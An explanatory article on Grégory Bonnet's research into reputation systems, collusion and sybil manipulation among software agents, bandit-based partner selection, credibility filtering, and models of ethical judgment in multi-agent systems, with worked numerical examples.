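# Grégory Bonnet's research on trust, reputation and manipulation in multi-agent systems

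## How reputation systems work and how agents cheat them

A multi-agent system is a set of programs, called agents, that make their own decisions and interact with one another. Many such systems, including file-sharing networks and online marketplaces, are open, meaning that different people build the agents and that agents can join or leave freely. An agent in an open system often needs something it can't produce itself, such as a file or computing time, and must get it from another agent. Providers differ in skill, and some are dishonest, because a bad service can take fewer resources to provide than a good one. No authority vouches for any of them. A common response is a reputation system, in which agents rate their dealings, share the ratings, and consult them before choosing a partner.

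Grégory Bonnet, a computer scientist at the University of Caen Normandy, has published on cheating in these systems since 2012, but first studied agents that had no incentive to cheat. Bonnet (2008), *Coopération au sein d'une constellation de satellites*, a doctoral thesis at Toulouse, worked out how observation satellites could share tasks when their orbits crossed. A neighbour's announced plan was unreliable only because it might be out of date. The online publication list dblp, *Grégory Bonnet*, shows several years of papers on peer-to-peer networks, where users' machines serve one another directly, between the thesis and the first paper on reputation in 2012.

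### Trust, feedback and reputation

*Confidentialité dans les systèmes de réputation* (Bonnet, Vercouter and Lelerre, 2022), which tests whether noise and delays can protect the agents who give ratings, starts by describing the basic cycle of a reputation system. An agent picks a provider, observes what it gets, evaluates the result and updates its trust in that provider. Trust in this sense is an agent's private estimate of another agent's reliability, based on its own past dealings. This cycle assumes that an agent can tell a good service from a bad one when it receives it.

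Trust alone doesn't help an agent judge a stranger, and it ignores what other agents have already learned. So agents also share feedback, which reports on their dealings with a third agent. They may send it to a central authority, broadcast it, pass it from neighbour to neighbour or provide it on request. A reputation function then combines the feedback of several agents into a single value for each provider, which an agent uses when it next chooses a partner.

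To put ratings in a common form, each agent in the 2022 article gives every interaction a value v between −1 and 1, then splits it into a good part, r = (1 + v)/2, and a bad part, s = (1 − v)/2. A fairly satisfactory interaction with v = 0.5 counts as 0.75 of a good interaction and 0.25 of a bad one. Each agent keeps running totals of r and s for every partner.

### BetaReputation and EigenTrust

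Bonnet's papers repeatedly use two standard reputation functions: BetaReputation, which Audun Jøsang and Roslan Ismail published in 2002, and EigenTrust, which Sepandar Kamvar, Mario Schlosser and Hector Garcia-Molina published in 2003. Bonnet and colleagues chose them as test cases partly because they are opposites. BetaReputation is personalised, so two agents can compute different reputations for the same provider, and each value is meaningful on its own. EigenTrust gives each provider one reputation for the whole system, and only the order of the values matters.

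In BetaReputation, the score of a provider j is

Rep(j) = (R − S) / (R + S + 2)

where R is the good feedback about j and S the bad feedback, both weighted by the judging agent's trust in each witness. The score runs from −1 to 1. It is a rescaled probability: (R + 1)/(R + S + 2) estimates the chance that the next dealing with j will be good, and stretching that figure to run from −1 to 1 gives the formula above. A provider with no feedback scores 0, and the 2 in the denominator keeps scores near 0 while evidence is thin. BetaReputation also has a forgetting factor between 0 and 1, which multiplies the old totals each time a new dealing comes in, so that recent conduct counts for more.

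The weighting is where trust comes in. Write g and b for the judge's own good and bad dealings with a witness, and G and B for the good and bad dealings that the witness reports having had with j. The witness then adds

2gG / ((b + 2)(G + B + 2) + 2g)

to R, and the same expression with B in place of the G on top to S. The sum runs over all witnesses other than the judge and j, so the judge's own experience with j does not enter it.

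As a made-up example, suppose the judge has had eight good dealings and no bad ones with a witness, who reports ten bad dealings with j and no good ones. The witness adds 2 × 8 × 10 / (2 × 12 + 16) = 4 to S and nothing to R, so j scores −4/6, or about −0.67. Then five colluders, with whom the judge has the same good record, each report ten good dealings with j and no bad ones. Each adds 4 to R, so R = 20 while S stays at 4, and j's score rises to 16/26, or about 0.62. The judge's estimate of the probability that j will deliver rises from 17% to 81%. The arithmetic would be the same if j were a good provider, the lone witness were slandering it and the other five were telling the truth.

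Colluders without a good record would have achieved nothing, because with g = 0 the whole expression is zero, however many good dealings they report. They must first earn trust, which in this example takes forty good dealings with this judge. Because the scores are personalised, that record gives them no influence over a judge who has never dealt with them. Bad service also reduces a witness's influence: after eight good and eight bad dealings, a colluder's report would add about 1.2 instead of 4.

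Adding colluders raises a score more effectively than exaggerating reports. A witness's contribution can never exceed 2g/(b + 2), which is 8 here, however many good dealings it reports. One colluder who reports a million good dealings with j would lift the score to about 0.29, and two colluders who report ten each would lift it just as much.

BetaReputation weights a witness's testimony by how well the witness has served the judge. This is a weakness that matters for Bonnet's later work, because an agent can provide good service and still give dishonest testimony. Researchers use the word credibility for how far an agent's feedback can be believed, as distinct from how well it provides services. The five colluders exploit BetaReputation's use of service quality as a stand-in for credibility.

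EigenTrust starts from the same totals. Each agent i computes a share of trust for every other agent j:

c(i,j) = max(r(i,j) − s(i,j), 0) / Σₖ max(r(i,k) − s(i,k), 0)

In effect each agent has one unit of trust to hand out, and divides it among the agents that have served it well more often than badly. An agent with a surplus of eight good dealings with one partner and two with another gives them 0.8 and 0.2. A partner with whom bad dealings outnumber good ones gets zero, and so does a stranger. An agent with nobody to trust gives everyone an equal default share. The function then puts all the shares into a matrix C and repeats the calculation

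Rep(new) = (1 − α) × Cᵀ × Rep(old) + α × p

until the values settle. Here Cᵀ is the matrix with its rows and columns swapped, p is a list of starting reputations, and α is a number above 0 and at most 1 that guarantees the process converges. In words, an agent's reputation is the sum of the shares that others give it, each counted in proportion to the giver's own reputation, plus a slice of its starting value. Praise from well-regarded agents counts for more.

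Bonnet and colleagues point out that EigenTrust usually settles faster than BetaReputation because it uses every agent's feedback. In BetaReputation, an agent judging another gets nothing from witnesses it has never dealt with. Using everyone's feedback also means that a coalition that successfully manipulates EigenTrust misleads every agent at once.

### How agents cheat

In his thesis, Bonnet had already sorted thirteen published trust models by the worst behavior they allow for. Only two allowed for agents that lie outright. Jøsang and Ismail's model was in the group that allows for agents hiding or slanting information but not inventing it.

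The general word for cheating in this literature is manipulation. *Manipulation on multi-agents systems*, the 2015 Caen thesis of Bonnet's co-author Thibaut Vallée, uses it for strategic behaviour in general. In a reputation system, agents manipulate by distorting or escaping reputations for their own benefit.

The most direct way to cheat is to lie in feedback. Promotion raises an agent's reputation with false praise, and slander lowers it with false complaints. The harm slander does depends on the reputation function. In BetaReputation, a false report of bad dealings lowers the victim's score. In EigenTrust, a slanderer can only give its victim a share of zero, the same as the victim would get from a stranger. Designers can't simply make every system insensitive to bad reports because, as Hoffman, Zage and Nita-Rotaru explain in *A Survey of Attack and Defense Techniques for Reputation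 Systems*, the less a system reacts to negative feedback, the longer a real cheat can carry on before its reputation falls.

A single liar seldom achieves much, so liars tend to work together. Collusion is coordinated manipulation by a group, which Bonnet's papers call a malicious coalition. *Attacks and vulnerabilities of trust and reputation models*, a 2013 book chapter by Such, gives the example of buyers who praise a seller for fake sales so that the seller can cheat other buyers. Requiring proof of each sale doesn't prevent collusion, because colluders can make real trades with one another and so produce genuine positive feedback faster than honest agents do. Hoffman and colleagues cite Maze, a file-sharing system where observers saw this pattern.

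An agent with no accomplices can create them through a sybil attack, in which it operates under several false identities that vouch for one another or crowd the market. For example, a seller can offer the same product under several names to improve its odds of being picked. Authentication doesn't prevent this, because a buyer can be sure that it is dealing with "seller1" without knowing that "seller2" is the same agent. The two reference functions also treat new identities differently. In BetaReputation, a new identity has no influence until it has served the judge well. In EigenTrust, if the designer spreads the starting reputations p evenly, every new identity starts with a little reputation, which it can pass to its owner by reporting good dealings with it.

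Whitewashing also exploits identities that are easy to create, but the agent uses them one after another. It cheats until its reputation is ruined, leaves, and comes back under a new name. Provider j in the example above, stuck at −0.67, could return to BetaReputation as a newcomer with a score of 0. The obvious response is to treat newcomers as badly as known cheats, but this puts honest newcomers at a disadvantage. EigenTrust does roughly this, since it gives both a share of zero.

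The term "oscillating attack" has two meanings. Hoffman and colleagues use it for colluders who split into teams that take turns cheating. While one team cheats, the other behaves well to rebuild its reputation and supports the cheating team. In *Using KL Divergence for Credibility Assessment*, Vallée and Bonnet (2015) use it for a coalition that combines false praise and slander with whitewashing, so its members lie until nobody believes them and then start afresh. In both cases the attackers' behaviour changes over time, so a long average of their past behaviour is a poor guide to what they will do next.

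Agents can cheat without false feedback or false names. A seller can build a good reputation through many honest small sales and then use it to cheat on a large one, because ratings usually ignore the value of a sale. It can also make many bad sales quickly, before the first complaints register. Such lists both attacks, which are hard to catch by looking for lies because every rating is true.

### Choosing a partner

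Even when reputations are based on honest reports, an agent must decide how to use them. If agents always choose the provider with the best reputation, they stop learning about the others. The quality of a provider's work varies, so a good provider may do badly the first time. Its score then drops, nobody chooses it again, and nobody finds out that the score was wrong.

Vallée and Bonnet treat the choice of partner as a multi-armed bandit problem, named after a gambler who faces a row of slot machines with unknown payouts. The gambler can exploit, by playing the machine that has paid best so far, or explore, by trying another to learn more about it. Researchers measure success by regret, the gain lost by not dealing with the best available partner. A selection policy is the rule that balances exploiting and exploring, and Bonnet and colleagues compare three such policies.

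Epsilon-greedy is the crudest. With probability 1 − ε the agent takes the best-reputed provider, and with probability ε it picks one at random. If there are n candidates and the random draw includes the favourite, then

P(best) = 1 − ε + ε/n

and every other candidate has a chance of ε/n. The trouble is that a provider known to be terrible gets the same chance as one about which nobody knows anything, although only the unknown one is worth a try.

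UCB, short for upper confidence bound, directs the exploration better. It adds a bonus to each reputation, and the bonus is large for providers with few observations. The formula printed in the 2022 article gives no bonus to a provider that the agent has never tried, which contradicts the article's own explanation and is probably a misprint. The standard version, which Peter Auer, Nicolò Cesa-Bianchi and Paul Fischer published in 2002, has the agent try everyone once and then choose the provider with the highest value of

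Rep(j) + √(2 ln n / n(j))

where n is the number of dealings so far and n(j) the number with j. After 100 dealings, a provider tried 50 times gets a bonus of about 0.43 and one tried twice gets about 2.15. Between these two, the agent will go back to the neglected provider unless its score is lower than the other's by more than about 1.72, and BetaReputation scores can never differ by more than 2. UCB performs very well when providers are consistent and poorly when their reliability changes over time. An agent that builds up trust in order to betray it is a provider of the changeable kind. A whitewasher may profit too, since a new name has few observations and so attracts a large bonus.

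Softmax copes better with changing behaviour, though it does less well than UCB when providers are steady. The agent chooses at random, but with odds that favour good reputations:

P(j) = exp(β × Rep(j)) / Σₖ exp(β × Rep(k))

The parameter β sets how strongly reputation affects an agent's choice of provider. If two providers have scores of 0.62 and −0.67, the agent picks each half the time at β = 0, picks the higher-scoring one about 78% of the time at β = 1, and picks it almost always at β = 5.

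A policy that works with one reputation function can fail with another. EigenTrust's values normally add up to one across the whole system, so with 50 agents the average is 0.02 and the differences between agents are tiny. Bonnet and colleagues found that softmax then chooses almost at random unless β is high, and that UCB oscillates because its exploration bonus periodically outweighs the reputations.

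## Deterring collusion and filtering false feedback, 2012–2015

A designer who can't stop agents from creating false identities can try to make those identities less useful. Bonnet took this approach in a 2012 paper whose title, as dblp lists it, begins *A Protocol Based on a Game-Theoretic Dilemma*. The protocol mainly targets coalitions that use false identities to promote themselves. Honest agents also adopt false names to fool the colluders, which forces the colluders into a dilemma.

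Bonnet treats the dilemma as a game and solves for a mixed-strategy equilibrium, in which each side picks between actions at random with fixed odds and neither can do better by changing its own odds. He shows that the malicious agents' best response is to give up most of their manipulations.

A made-up game shows how decoys can have this effect. A colluder meets an unfamiliar identity, which may belong to an accomplice or be an honest agent's decoy, and must decide whether to vouch for it. If the colluder vouches for an accomplice, it gains 4 and the honest side loses 5. Vouching for a decoy exposes the colluder, who loses 6. If the colluder refuses to vouch, its payoff is 0. The honest side also loses 1 for each decoy.

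Neither side can settle on a single action, because colluders always vouch when there are no decoys, which makes decoys worth sending, and stop vouching when every unfamiliar identity is a decoy, which makes the decoys useless. At equilibrium, the honest side sends a decoy 40% of the time, so the colluder gains nothing on average by vouching (0.6 × 4 − 0.4 × 6 = 0). The colluder vouches 20% of the time, so the honest side loses 1 on average whether or not it sends a decoy. That 20% is the honest side's loss from sending a decoy divided by its loss from a successful manipulation. Harsher penalties for exposed colluders would let the honest side send fewer decoys, but colluders would cheat less often only if the loss from sending a decoy were smaller or the loss from a successful manipulation were larger.

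An equilibrium result applies to colluders that work out their best response and follow it. A colluder that miscalculates, or that wants to damage the system whatever it loses itself, may keep cheating. Bonnet published French versions of the work in 2013 and 2014, and the 2014 title refers to several dilemmas instead of one.

### Manipulation when agents form groups

Bonnet also studied false identities outside reputation systems. *A study of sybil manipulations in hedonic games* (2014), which he wrote with Thibaut Vallée, Bruno Zanuttini and François Bourdon, examines them in a setting where agents form groups instead of choosing single partners.

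In a hedonic game, as *Existence of Stability in Hedonic Coalition Formation Games* (2012) defines it, each player ranks all the coalitions that it could belong to. "Coalition" here means any group, with no suggestion of malice. An outcome divides the players into coalitions. Vallée and Bonnet (2018), in *Jeux de coalitions hédoniques à concepts de solution multiples*, give the example of car-sharing, where travellers care about whom they ride with. A good division should be stable, and three kinds of stability matter here:

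- A division is Nash stable if no agent would rather join another existing coalition or be alone.
- It is individually stable if no agent would rather make such a move and find that nobody in the new coalition objects.
- It is core stable if no group of agents would all rather leave and form a new coalition together.

In one of the 2018 article's examples, there are two agents: the first wants to be alone, and the second wants to be with the first. If they are together, the first leaves, so that division is unstable in all three senses. If they are apart, the second wants to join the first, so the game has no Nash-stable division. But being apart is individually stable and core stable, because the first would object to the second joining.

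Core stability can also fail where Nash stability holds. Two travellers in different cars may each not want to join the other's car, but both prefer to leave and share a third.

In the thesis *Manipulation on multi-agents systems*, Vallée looks for the minimal conditions under which manipulation works, identifies three minimal manipulations built from false preferences and false identities, and studies them theoretically and empirically. Nash stability is robust to these manipulations, but individual stability and core stability are not.

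The definitions suggest that this is because individual and core stability both depend on other agents' consent, so an agent can keep a division from changing by pretending to object to a move, or by creating a false identity that objects. Objections don't count under Nash stability, which Vallée and Bonnet describe as a model of individualists who consider only their own preferences.

Nash stability is robust, but it can still be manipulated. Suppose two drivers and two passengers must pair off, one passenger to a car, and everyone prefers any such pair to travelling alone. Driver 1 prefers passenger 1 and driver 2 prefers passenger 2, but passenger 1 prefers driver 2 and passenger 2 prefers driver 1. Two divisions are Nash stable: one gives both drivers their favourite, and the other gives both passengers theirs. If passenger 1 falsely claims to prefer travelling alone to riding with driver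 1, only the division that suits the passengers remains stable. The lie helps passenger 1 even under Nash stability, so Vallée's result must concern how well the three manipulations work in general.

Nash stability also has a practical drawback. A Nash-stable division may not exist, as the two-agent game shows, and under most kinds of stability, finding a stable division is computationally hard. The 2018 article lets each agent apply its own kind of stability. In *Modélisation de valeurs humaines*, Vallée, Bonnet and de Swarte use hedonic games to model virtues.

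### Reputation as a bandit problem

In hedonic games, preferences usually stay fixed while the players look for a stable division, but agents in a reputation system interact repeatedly and learn as they go. Vallée, Bonnet and Bourdon used the multi-armed bandit for this setting in the other 2014 paper, *Multi-Armed Bandit Policies for Reputation Systems*.

In Vallée and Bonnet's 2015 version, each request for a service is one pull of a bandit arm, and the reward is drawn from an unknown probability distribution whose mean is the provider's expertise at that service. An agent's trust in a provider consists of the mean and standard deviation of the rewards it has observed. A witness gives feedback by sharing its whole list of observed rewards.

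The analogy is imperfect because a gambler learns only from their own pulls, whereas agents also receive reports, some of which are false, about other agents' interactions. Agents can also behave well at first to win trust, which slot machines don't do. The model also assumes that feedback is free. Güneş, Norman and Tran-Thanh drop that assumption in another bandit model of trust, where an agent has one limited budget for both witness reports and interactions.

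In the 2014 experiments, some selection policies were more robust to manipulation but cost malicious agents nothing to manipulate, while others were open to manipulation only at a cost. Robustness alone is therefore an incomplete measure, because a coalition can repeat a cost-free attack as often as it likes. In the thesis, Vallée reports that when the designer tunes the amount of exploration to the reputation system, agents deal with malicious agents less often and manipulation costs more.

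Softmax's β parameter must be tuned to the reputation system, because the same β gives very different odds when scores are on different scales. With β = 5, BetaReputation scores of 0.62 and −0.67 give odds of exp(5 × 1.29), or about 630 to 1, in favour of the higher-scoring provider. If two EigenTrust values differ by 0.02, the same β gives odds of only 1.1 to 1, and the designer would need a β of about 320 to reach 630 to 1.

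Agents that explore too little get stuck with whichever provider a coalition has promoted, while those that explore too much keep dealing with providers they know are malicious. If 10 of 100 providers are malicious, an epsilon-greedy agent that picks at random a fifth of the time gives them 2% of its dealings even when it knows who they are. Exploration probably makes manipulation harder because agents keep collecting first-hand evidence that contradicts the false feedback, and the coalition must then provide more good service or more false feedback to keep its standing.

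### Testing whether feedback is credible

A good selection policy limits the harm from false feedback but leaves the feedback in the system, so Vallée and Bonnet tried to remove it. In their 2015 test, an agent compares a witness's report about a provider with its own observations of that provider, whereas BetaReputation judges the witness by the services it provides.

The comparison uses the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. For distributions with densities p and q, it is

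D(p‖q) = ∫ p(x) ln( p(x) / q(x) ) dx

It is zero when the two are identical and grows as they move apart. The judge i fits a normal distribution (a bell curve) to its own observations, with mean μᵢ and standard deviation σᵢ. It fits another to the observations that witness j reports, with mean μⱼ and standard deviation σⱼ. For two bell curves the integral becomes

D = ln(σⱼ/σᵢ) + (σᵢ² + (μᵢ − μⱼ)²) / (2σⱼ²) − 1/2

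The judge accepts the report as credible if D is no greater than a threshold δ. To set δ, Vallée and Bonnet take the judge's own curve, shift it by 1.96σᵢ/√n, where n is the number of observations in the report, and measure the divergence between the original and the shifted curve. The factor 1.96 comes from the usual 95% confidence interval for a mean. The result is

δ = 1.96² / (2n) ≈ 1.92/n

Suppose a report has the same spread as the judge's observations, but a mean half a standard deviation away. Its divergence is 0.5²/2 = 0.125. The judge rejects the report with 20 observations, where the threshold is 0.096, but accepts it with 10, where the threshold is 0.192. The threshold is lower for larger samples because they should give more accurate estimates.

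The test also catches reports with the right mean and the wrong spread. If the reported standard deviation is twice the judge's, the divergence is about 0.32, and if it is half the judge's, the divergence is about 0.81. The test therefore penalizes too little spread more than too much. A false report that repeats the same reward ten times has a standard deviation of zero, which makes the divergence infinite.

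The filter can also reject honest reports. Vallée and Bonnet say the threshold reflects the judge's confidence in its own observations, but the formula contains only the number of observations in the witness's report. Ignoring differences in spread, a judge that knew the provider's true average would accept 95% of honest reports. A judge with only as many observations as the witness would accept about 83%, because its own average is also uncertain. A judge with four observations would accept only about 30% of honest reports based on a hundred observations.

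Liars can also exploit the formula by choosing how many observations to report. A report of 100 observations can shift the mean by about 0.2 standard deviations and still pass, while a report of 10 can shift it by about 0.62. If the judge pools all the observations it accepts, ten colluders who report ten observations each can pull its estimate about three times as far as one colluder who reports a hundred.

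Vallée and Bonnet built three filters on this test:

- KL-filtering rejects every report that fails.
- k-faults rejects all feedback from a witness that has given at least k failing reports.
- k-lottocracy has k randomly chosen agents test the report, and accepts it only if a majority find it credible.

With KL-filtering, the judge can only test reports about providers it has already dealt with, although feedback is most useful about unfamiliar ones. With k-faults, the judge can use the witness's record of reporting on other providers, but that record is tied to an identity, so a whitewasher gets a clean one each time it returns under a new identity. With k-lottocracy, the judge relies on the experience of agents drawn by lot, which helps only if enough of them know the provider and are honest.

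### How the filters performed

Vallée and Bonnet simulated 100 agents, 10 of which colluded in an oscillating attack that combined false praise, slander and whitewashing. They compared the three filters, with k = 10, against two simpler methods. Individual estimation averages only an agent's own observations, while collective estimation also includes all the feedback the agent receives, unfiltered. They ran each simulation 50 times and plotted the mean regret over time. The paper gives no formula for regret, but low regret means agents are asking the best providers.

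For the first two settings, the system had already run for 100 time steps when 20 honest newcomers joined, and Vallée and Bonnet measured only the newcomers' regret. When every agent was honest, sharing feedback reduced regret. KL-filtering and k-faults did as well as unfiltered sharing, so rejecting some honest reports did not visibly increase regret. One likely reason is that the newcomers had dozens of experienced witnesses and could do without many of their reports. The k-lottocracy filter did worse than the other two.

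Unfiltered sharing did badly when the coalition was present, and all three filters reduced the damage. K-lottocracy was the most effective in the first steps, probably because newcomers could rely on agents that already knew the providers.

In the third setting, the coalition attacked while the system was starting up and every agent was new. The agents had no observations to test feedback against, so they began by discarding it, including honest reports, and their regret started high. As the agents gained experience, the false reports began to diverge from what the agents had seen, and the filters removed them. k-faults worked very well in this setting, even though the attackers were whitewashing. No filter was best in every setting, and a designer would have to know whether the system was new or established before choosing one.

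The coalition in these tests was only a tenth of the population, and a coalition that small particularly favours k-lottocracy. If the filter draws ten agents at random from a hundred, ten colluders have about a 1 in 31,000 chance of holding a majority, while forty would have a 15% chance. *Analysis of a Reputation System for Mobile Ad-Hoc Networks with Liars* (Mundinger and Le Boudec, 2007) studied a system that also tests how far reports deviate, and found that liars had no impact until their number passed a threshold. This also suggests that results for small coalitions may not carry over to large ones.

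Unfiltered averaging is also easy to beat because it accepts all feedback. BetaReputation already excludes witnesses that have never served the judge well, so a filter might improve it less. Vallée and Bonnet left tests on BetaReputation and EigenTrust to future work. Later in 2015, they and Bourdon published a French journal article covering both bandit policies and credibility.

The 2015 model also assumes that each provider's rewards for a given service follow a single distribution, which is the same for every agent and never changes. A provider that serves some agents well and cheats others breaks this assumption. The agents it has served well would reject truthful reports from those it has cheated, and under k-faults might eventually stop listening to them on any subject. The same would happen to the first agents to warn about a provider that has built up trust and begun to betray it.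 The test measures only disagreement, and an honest witness with a different experience can disagree with the judge as much as a liar does.

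## From reliability to ethical judgment, 2015–2018

Vallée and Bonnet's credibility filters assume that a provider serves every agent equally well, so honest agents have little reason to disagree about it. In 2015 Bonnet also began publishing on agents that disagree about right and wrong. A provider can deliver what a client ordered and still act in a way the client finds wrong. *De l’intérêt de l’éthique collective pour les systèmes multi-agents* (Cointe, Bonnet and Boissier, 2015) gives the example of an investment program that may follow the rules of responsible investment itself but have no way to tell whether its partners share its ethical principles.

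Bonnet wrote the paper with Nicolas Cointe, then a doctoral student, and Olivier Boissier, a researcher at the engineering school Mines Saint-Étienne. It sets out open problems but does not yet offer a full model. The three argue that research on ethical agents had looked only at how a single agent should behave. They ask how an agent could represent another agent's ethics, judge it, and use that judgment when deciding whether to cooperate.

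The paper came out of ETHICAA, a project that Bonnet coordinated and the French National Research Agency (ANR) funded. According to its entry under ANR's *CONTINT* programme, the project aimed to represent ethical principles, values and conflicts formally and to automate reasoning about them. In one of its scenarios, agents manage the privacy settings of people's social network accounts and come into conflict with one another or with the users. In *Ethics and autonomous agents*, one of the project's reports, Boissier, Bonnet and colleagues (2017) add that an agent should be able to justify its decisions so that other agents can judge them.

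### The ethical judgment process

In *Ethical Judgment of Agents’ Behaviors in Multi-Agent Systems*, Cointe, Bonnet and Boissier (2016) propose a model that an agent can use both to choose its own actions and to judge those of others. The model builds on a standard design in which a program explicitly records its beliefs and desires and uses them to decide what to do. They leave emotions out, so that an agent can justify its behaviour with its values, rules and principles.

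The model separates a theory of the good from a theory of the right. The agent uses the theory of the good, made up of moral values and moral rules, to determine which actions are moral. It uses the theory of the right, made up of ethical principles and a ranking of them, to decide what to do once it has weighed morals, desires and abilities. Stealing is immoral under most theories of the good, but many people would call it right for a starving orphan to steal an apple. Cointe, Bonnet and Boissier (2017), in *Jugement éthique dans le processus de décision d’un agent BDI*, add that the theft stops being right if the orphan can get the apple honestly, because judging whether an action is right involves comparing it with the available alternatives.

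The process has four steps. In the awareness step, the agent forms beliefs about the situation and desires about what should happen. In the evaluation step, it works out which actions are possible and which would satisfy a desire.

In the goodness step, the agent works out which actions are moral. It uses "value supports", which link an action in a given situation to a value. For example, giving to a poor agent supports generosity. It also uses moral rules, which attach a verdict to an action or a value, such as "quite good" for being honest with a liar. An action can be moral even if the agent can't carry it out or doesn't want to.

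In the rightness step, the agent tests each action against its ethical principles and chooses one using its ranking of those principles. Cointe and colleagues illustrate this with a case based on Benjamin Constant's objection to Kant. Agent A is hiding in B's house. C, who wants to kill A, asks B where A is and threatens to kill B as well. B's moral rules are to prevent murders and not to lie, and B wants to avoid trouble with C.

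B's top principle is the doctrine of double effect, which Thomas Aquinas proposed. It allows an action with a bad side effect if the action itself isn't bad, the agent doesn't intend the bad effect or use it as a means, and the good at stake is weighty enough. B's second principle is to avoid anything that a moral rule forbids, and its third is to do anything possible that a moral rule or a desire supports. Cointe and colleagues score B's options like this:

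| Action | Double effect | Not forbidden | Supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tell the truth | yes | no | yes |
| Lie | no | no | yes |
| Refuse to answer | yes | yes | yes |

Telling the truth and refusing to answer both satisfy the top principle, but refusing is the better choice because it also satisfies the second. Without that tie-break, B would face a dilemma.

It is odd that double effect permits telling a murderer where the victim is but not lying to him. In *Éthique collective dans les systèmes multi-agents*, Cointe, Bonnet and Boissier (2017) say the same doctrine favours the lie in a very similar case, where an agent must either lie to protect someone or endanger them by telling the truth. The agent's verdict depends on how somebody translates each principle into code.

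### Judging another agent

An agent judges another by running this process and checking whether the other's action is among the moral ones and among the right ones. Cointe and colleagues distinguish three kinds of judgment by how much the judging agent knows.

In a blind judgment, an agent judges another using only its own beliefs, desires, values and principles. In a partially informed judgment, it replaces some of these with the other agent's. It may use the other agent's view of the situation, or the other agent's moral rules, as when a person judges a doctor by the medical code. It may instead use the other agent's ethical principles, which helps it predict how that agent would judge it.

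In a fully informed judgment, the judge replaces all its own knowledge and ethics with those of the agent it is judging. It therefore tests only whether that agent has followed its own ethics, so an agent that thinks theft is right and steals would pass.

Cointe and colleagues show the difference with a small program about Robin Hood, in which agents can give, steal, tax, court or wait. Robin wants to court Marian and steal from the rich. He considers it moral to give to the poor, and he believes that Paul is the only poor agent. His top principle calls for an action that is possible, moral and desired, but no action qualifies because he does not want to give to Paul. Giving to Paul satisfies his second principle. Courting Marian and stealing from Prince John or Peter satisfy only the third and lower ones, so giving to Paul is the only right action.

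Little John then gives money to Peter. Robin and Little John agree that they should help the poor, but Robin believes that Peter is rich, while Little John believes that Peter is poor and Paul is rich. In a blind judgment, Robin therefore finds Little John unethical. When he repeats the judgment using Little John's beliefs instead of his own, he finds Little John ethical.

Under this program's strict blind test, Robin judges an agent unethical if it does anything other than what he considers best, so Little John would also have failed by waiting, or by courting Marian as Robin himself wants to. Cointe and colleagues acknowledge that the model has no degrees of rightness and leave them to future work.

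### From judgments to trust

A single action says little about an agent, and Cointe, Bonnet and Boissier (2017), in *Coopération entre agents autonomes fondée sur l’éthique*, extend the model to conduct over time. The judge evaluates each action it has observed during a period and combines the results into an "image" of the other agent:

image = weight of compliant actions / weight of all judged actions

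The image is a number from 0 to 1, which the judge converts into a category. In *Introduction to ethics in artificial agents*, a lecture that covers this model, Bonnet (2023) labels an image "faulty" below 0.4, "neutral" between 0.4 and 0.6, and "conformant" above 0.6.

In a made-up example, a judge has seen three compliant actions followed by a breach. With equal weights, the image is 3/4 = 0.75, which is conformant. If each action weighs twice as much as the one before it, the weights are 1, 2, 4 and 8, and the image is 7/15, or about 0.47, which is neutral.

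The judge can also build a moral image from a chosen set of moral rules. An investor could then have a good image of a trader on environmental matters and a bad one on honesty.

The formula does not adjust for a small number of observations. One compliant action gives an image of 1, the highest possible, whereas under BetaReputation one good dealing gives only a 2/3 chance that the next will be good. *Éthique collective* suggests addressing this with a moral rule against judging others on too few observations, rather than a change to the formula. The formula also treats behaviour as a set of actions, so, taken literally, it would count a harmful act only once even if an agent repeated it twenty times. Cointe and colleagues presumably meant to count every occurrence.

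The judge uses the image to decide whether to trust the other agent. Trust here is a belief that the agent chooses to form, whereas in Bonnet's reputation papers it is an estimate that an agent calculates from its own dealings. Forming the belief counts as an action, so the agent can apply its moral rules to it too. Cointe and colleagues call this an ethics of trust. In Bonnet's lecture, a forgiving agent considers only recent judgments, while an intransigent one trusts only agents whose behaviour it judges ethical. One of his example rules is that it is moral to be intransigent with agents on which human lives depend.

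*Ethics-Based Cooperation in Multi-agent Systems* (Cointe, Bonnet and Boissier, 2020), presented in Stockholm in 2018, adds the last step, in which the judge uses this trust when it cooperates with the agents it has judged.

### Tests on a simulated market

Cointe, Bonnet and Boissier tested these ideas on asset management, partly because investors had already written down what they considered ethical. *Multi-Agent Based Ethical Asset Management* (2016) describes their simulation of a stock market on JaCaMo, a platform for programming multi-agent systems. For each share, ten agents placed random orders to create activity. Eight more agents speculated on price trends, and two combined the same speculation with ethical judgment. Each agent started with a random portfolio worth about €500.

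The ethical agents had environmental values and information that EDF, the French national energy company, produced nuclear power. They classed nuclear power as good for fighting climate change but bad for promoting renewable energy. Trading EDF shares was therefore both moral and immoral, and all three of their ethical principles ruled out anything immoral. Legrand, a maker of electrical equipment, had a sustainable-forestry label, which made trading its shares moral.

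Cointe and colleagues plotted the portfolio of one ethical agent, which they describe as representative. The agent traded Legrand most often and never traded EDF. It kept any EDF shares it started with because its rules discouraged selling them as much as buying them. A human investor who objected to nuclear power would probably want to sell them.

This test showed that the agents followed their settings. It did not measure how much return they gave up by acting ethically. The agents judged only their own actions.

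By 2017 Cointe and colleagues had agents judging one another in a market with six assets. Some agents had ethics of various kinds and others had none. The agents' images of one another converged on values that matched their ethical settings. This is a useful check on the formula, but the conditions were easy, because the market broadcast all information and each agent's ethics were set in advance. Neither test included strategic agents that behaved well to win trust and then exploited it, only random traders, speculators and ethical traders.

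### Relative verdicts and feigned conduct

An agent usually judges others by its own values, so its verdict partly reflects those values. Cointe and colleagues accept this, stating that a judgment is always relative to the knowledge it is based on. In *Éthique collective* they add that an agent only compares another's ethics with its own and doesn't establish whether either is good in absolute terms. They think users should choose the values of the agents that serve them. In his lecture, Bonnet leaves the final decision to people and warns them to watch their own subjectivity.

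The reply is consistent, but it makes trust depend on shared values. In *Éthique collective*, Robin Hood and Little John form the Merry Men after noticing that their ethics are similar, and the Sheriff of Nottingham gathers agents that share his view of theft. Two traders whose moral rules allowed market manipulation could find each other in the same way, judge each other ethical and form a malicious coalition.

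An agent could also feign good conduct. An image records only what an agent has done, so a sincere agent and a pretender with the same record get the same image. Bonnet describes programmed ethics as a simulation in which the agent isn't ethical, but a human observer can judge its decisions to be so. On that view, the danger comes only when the agent stops pretending. After 20 compliant actions followed by 5 breaches, an equally weighted image is still 0.8, well within the conformant range. An image based only on the last five actions would be 0, but the pretender could restore it to 1 with five good actions.

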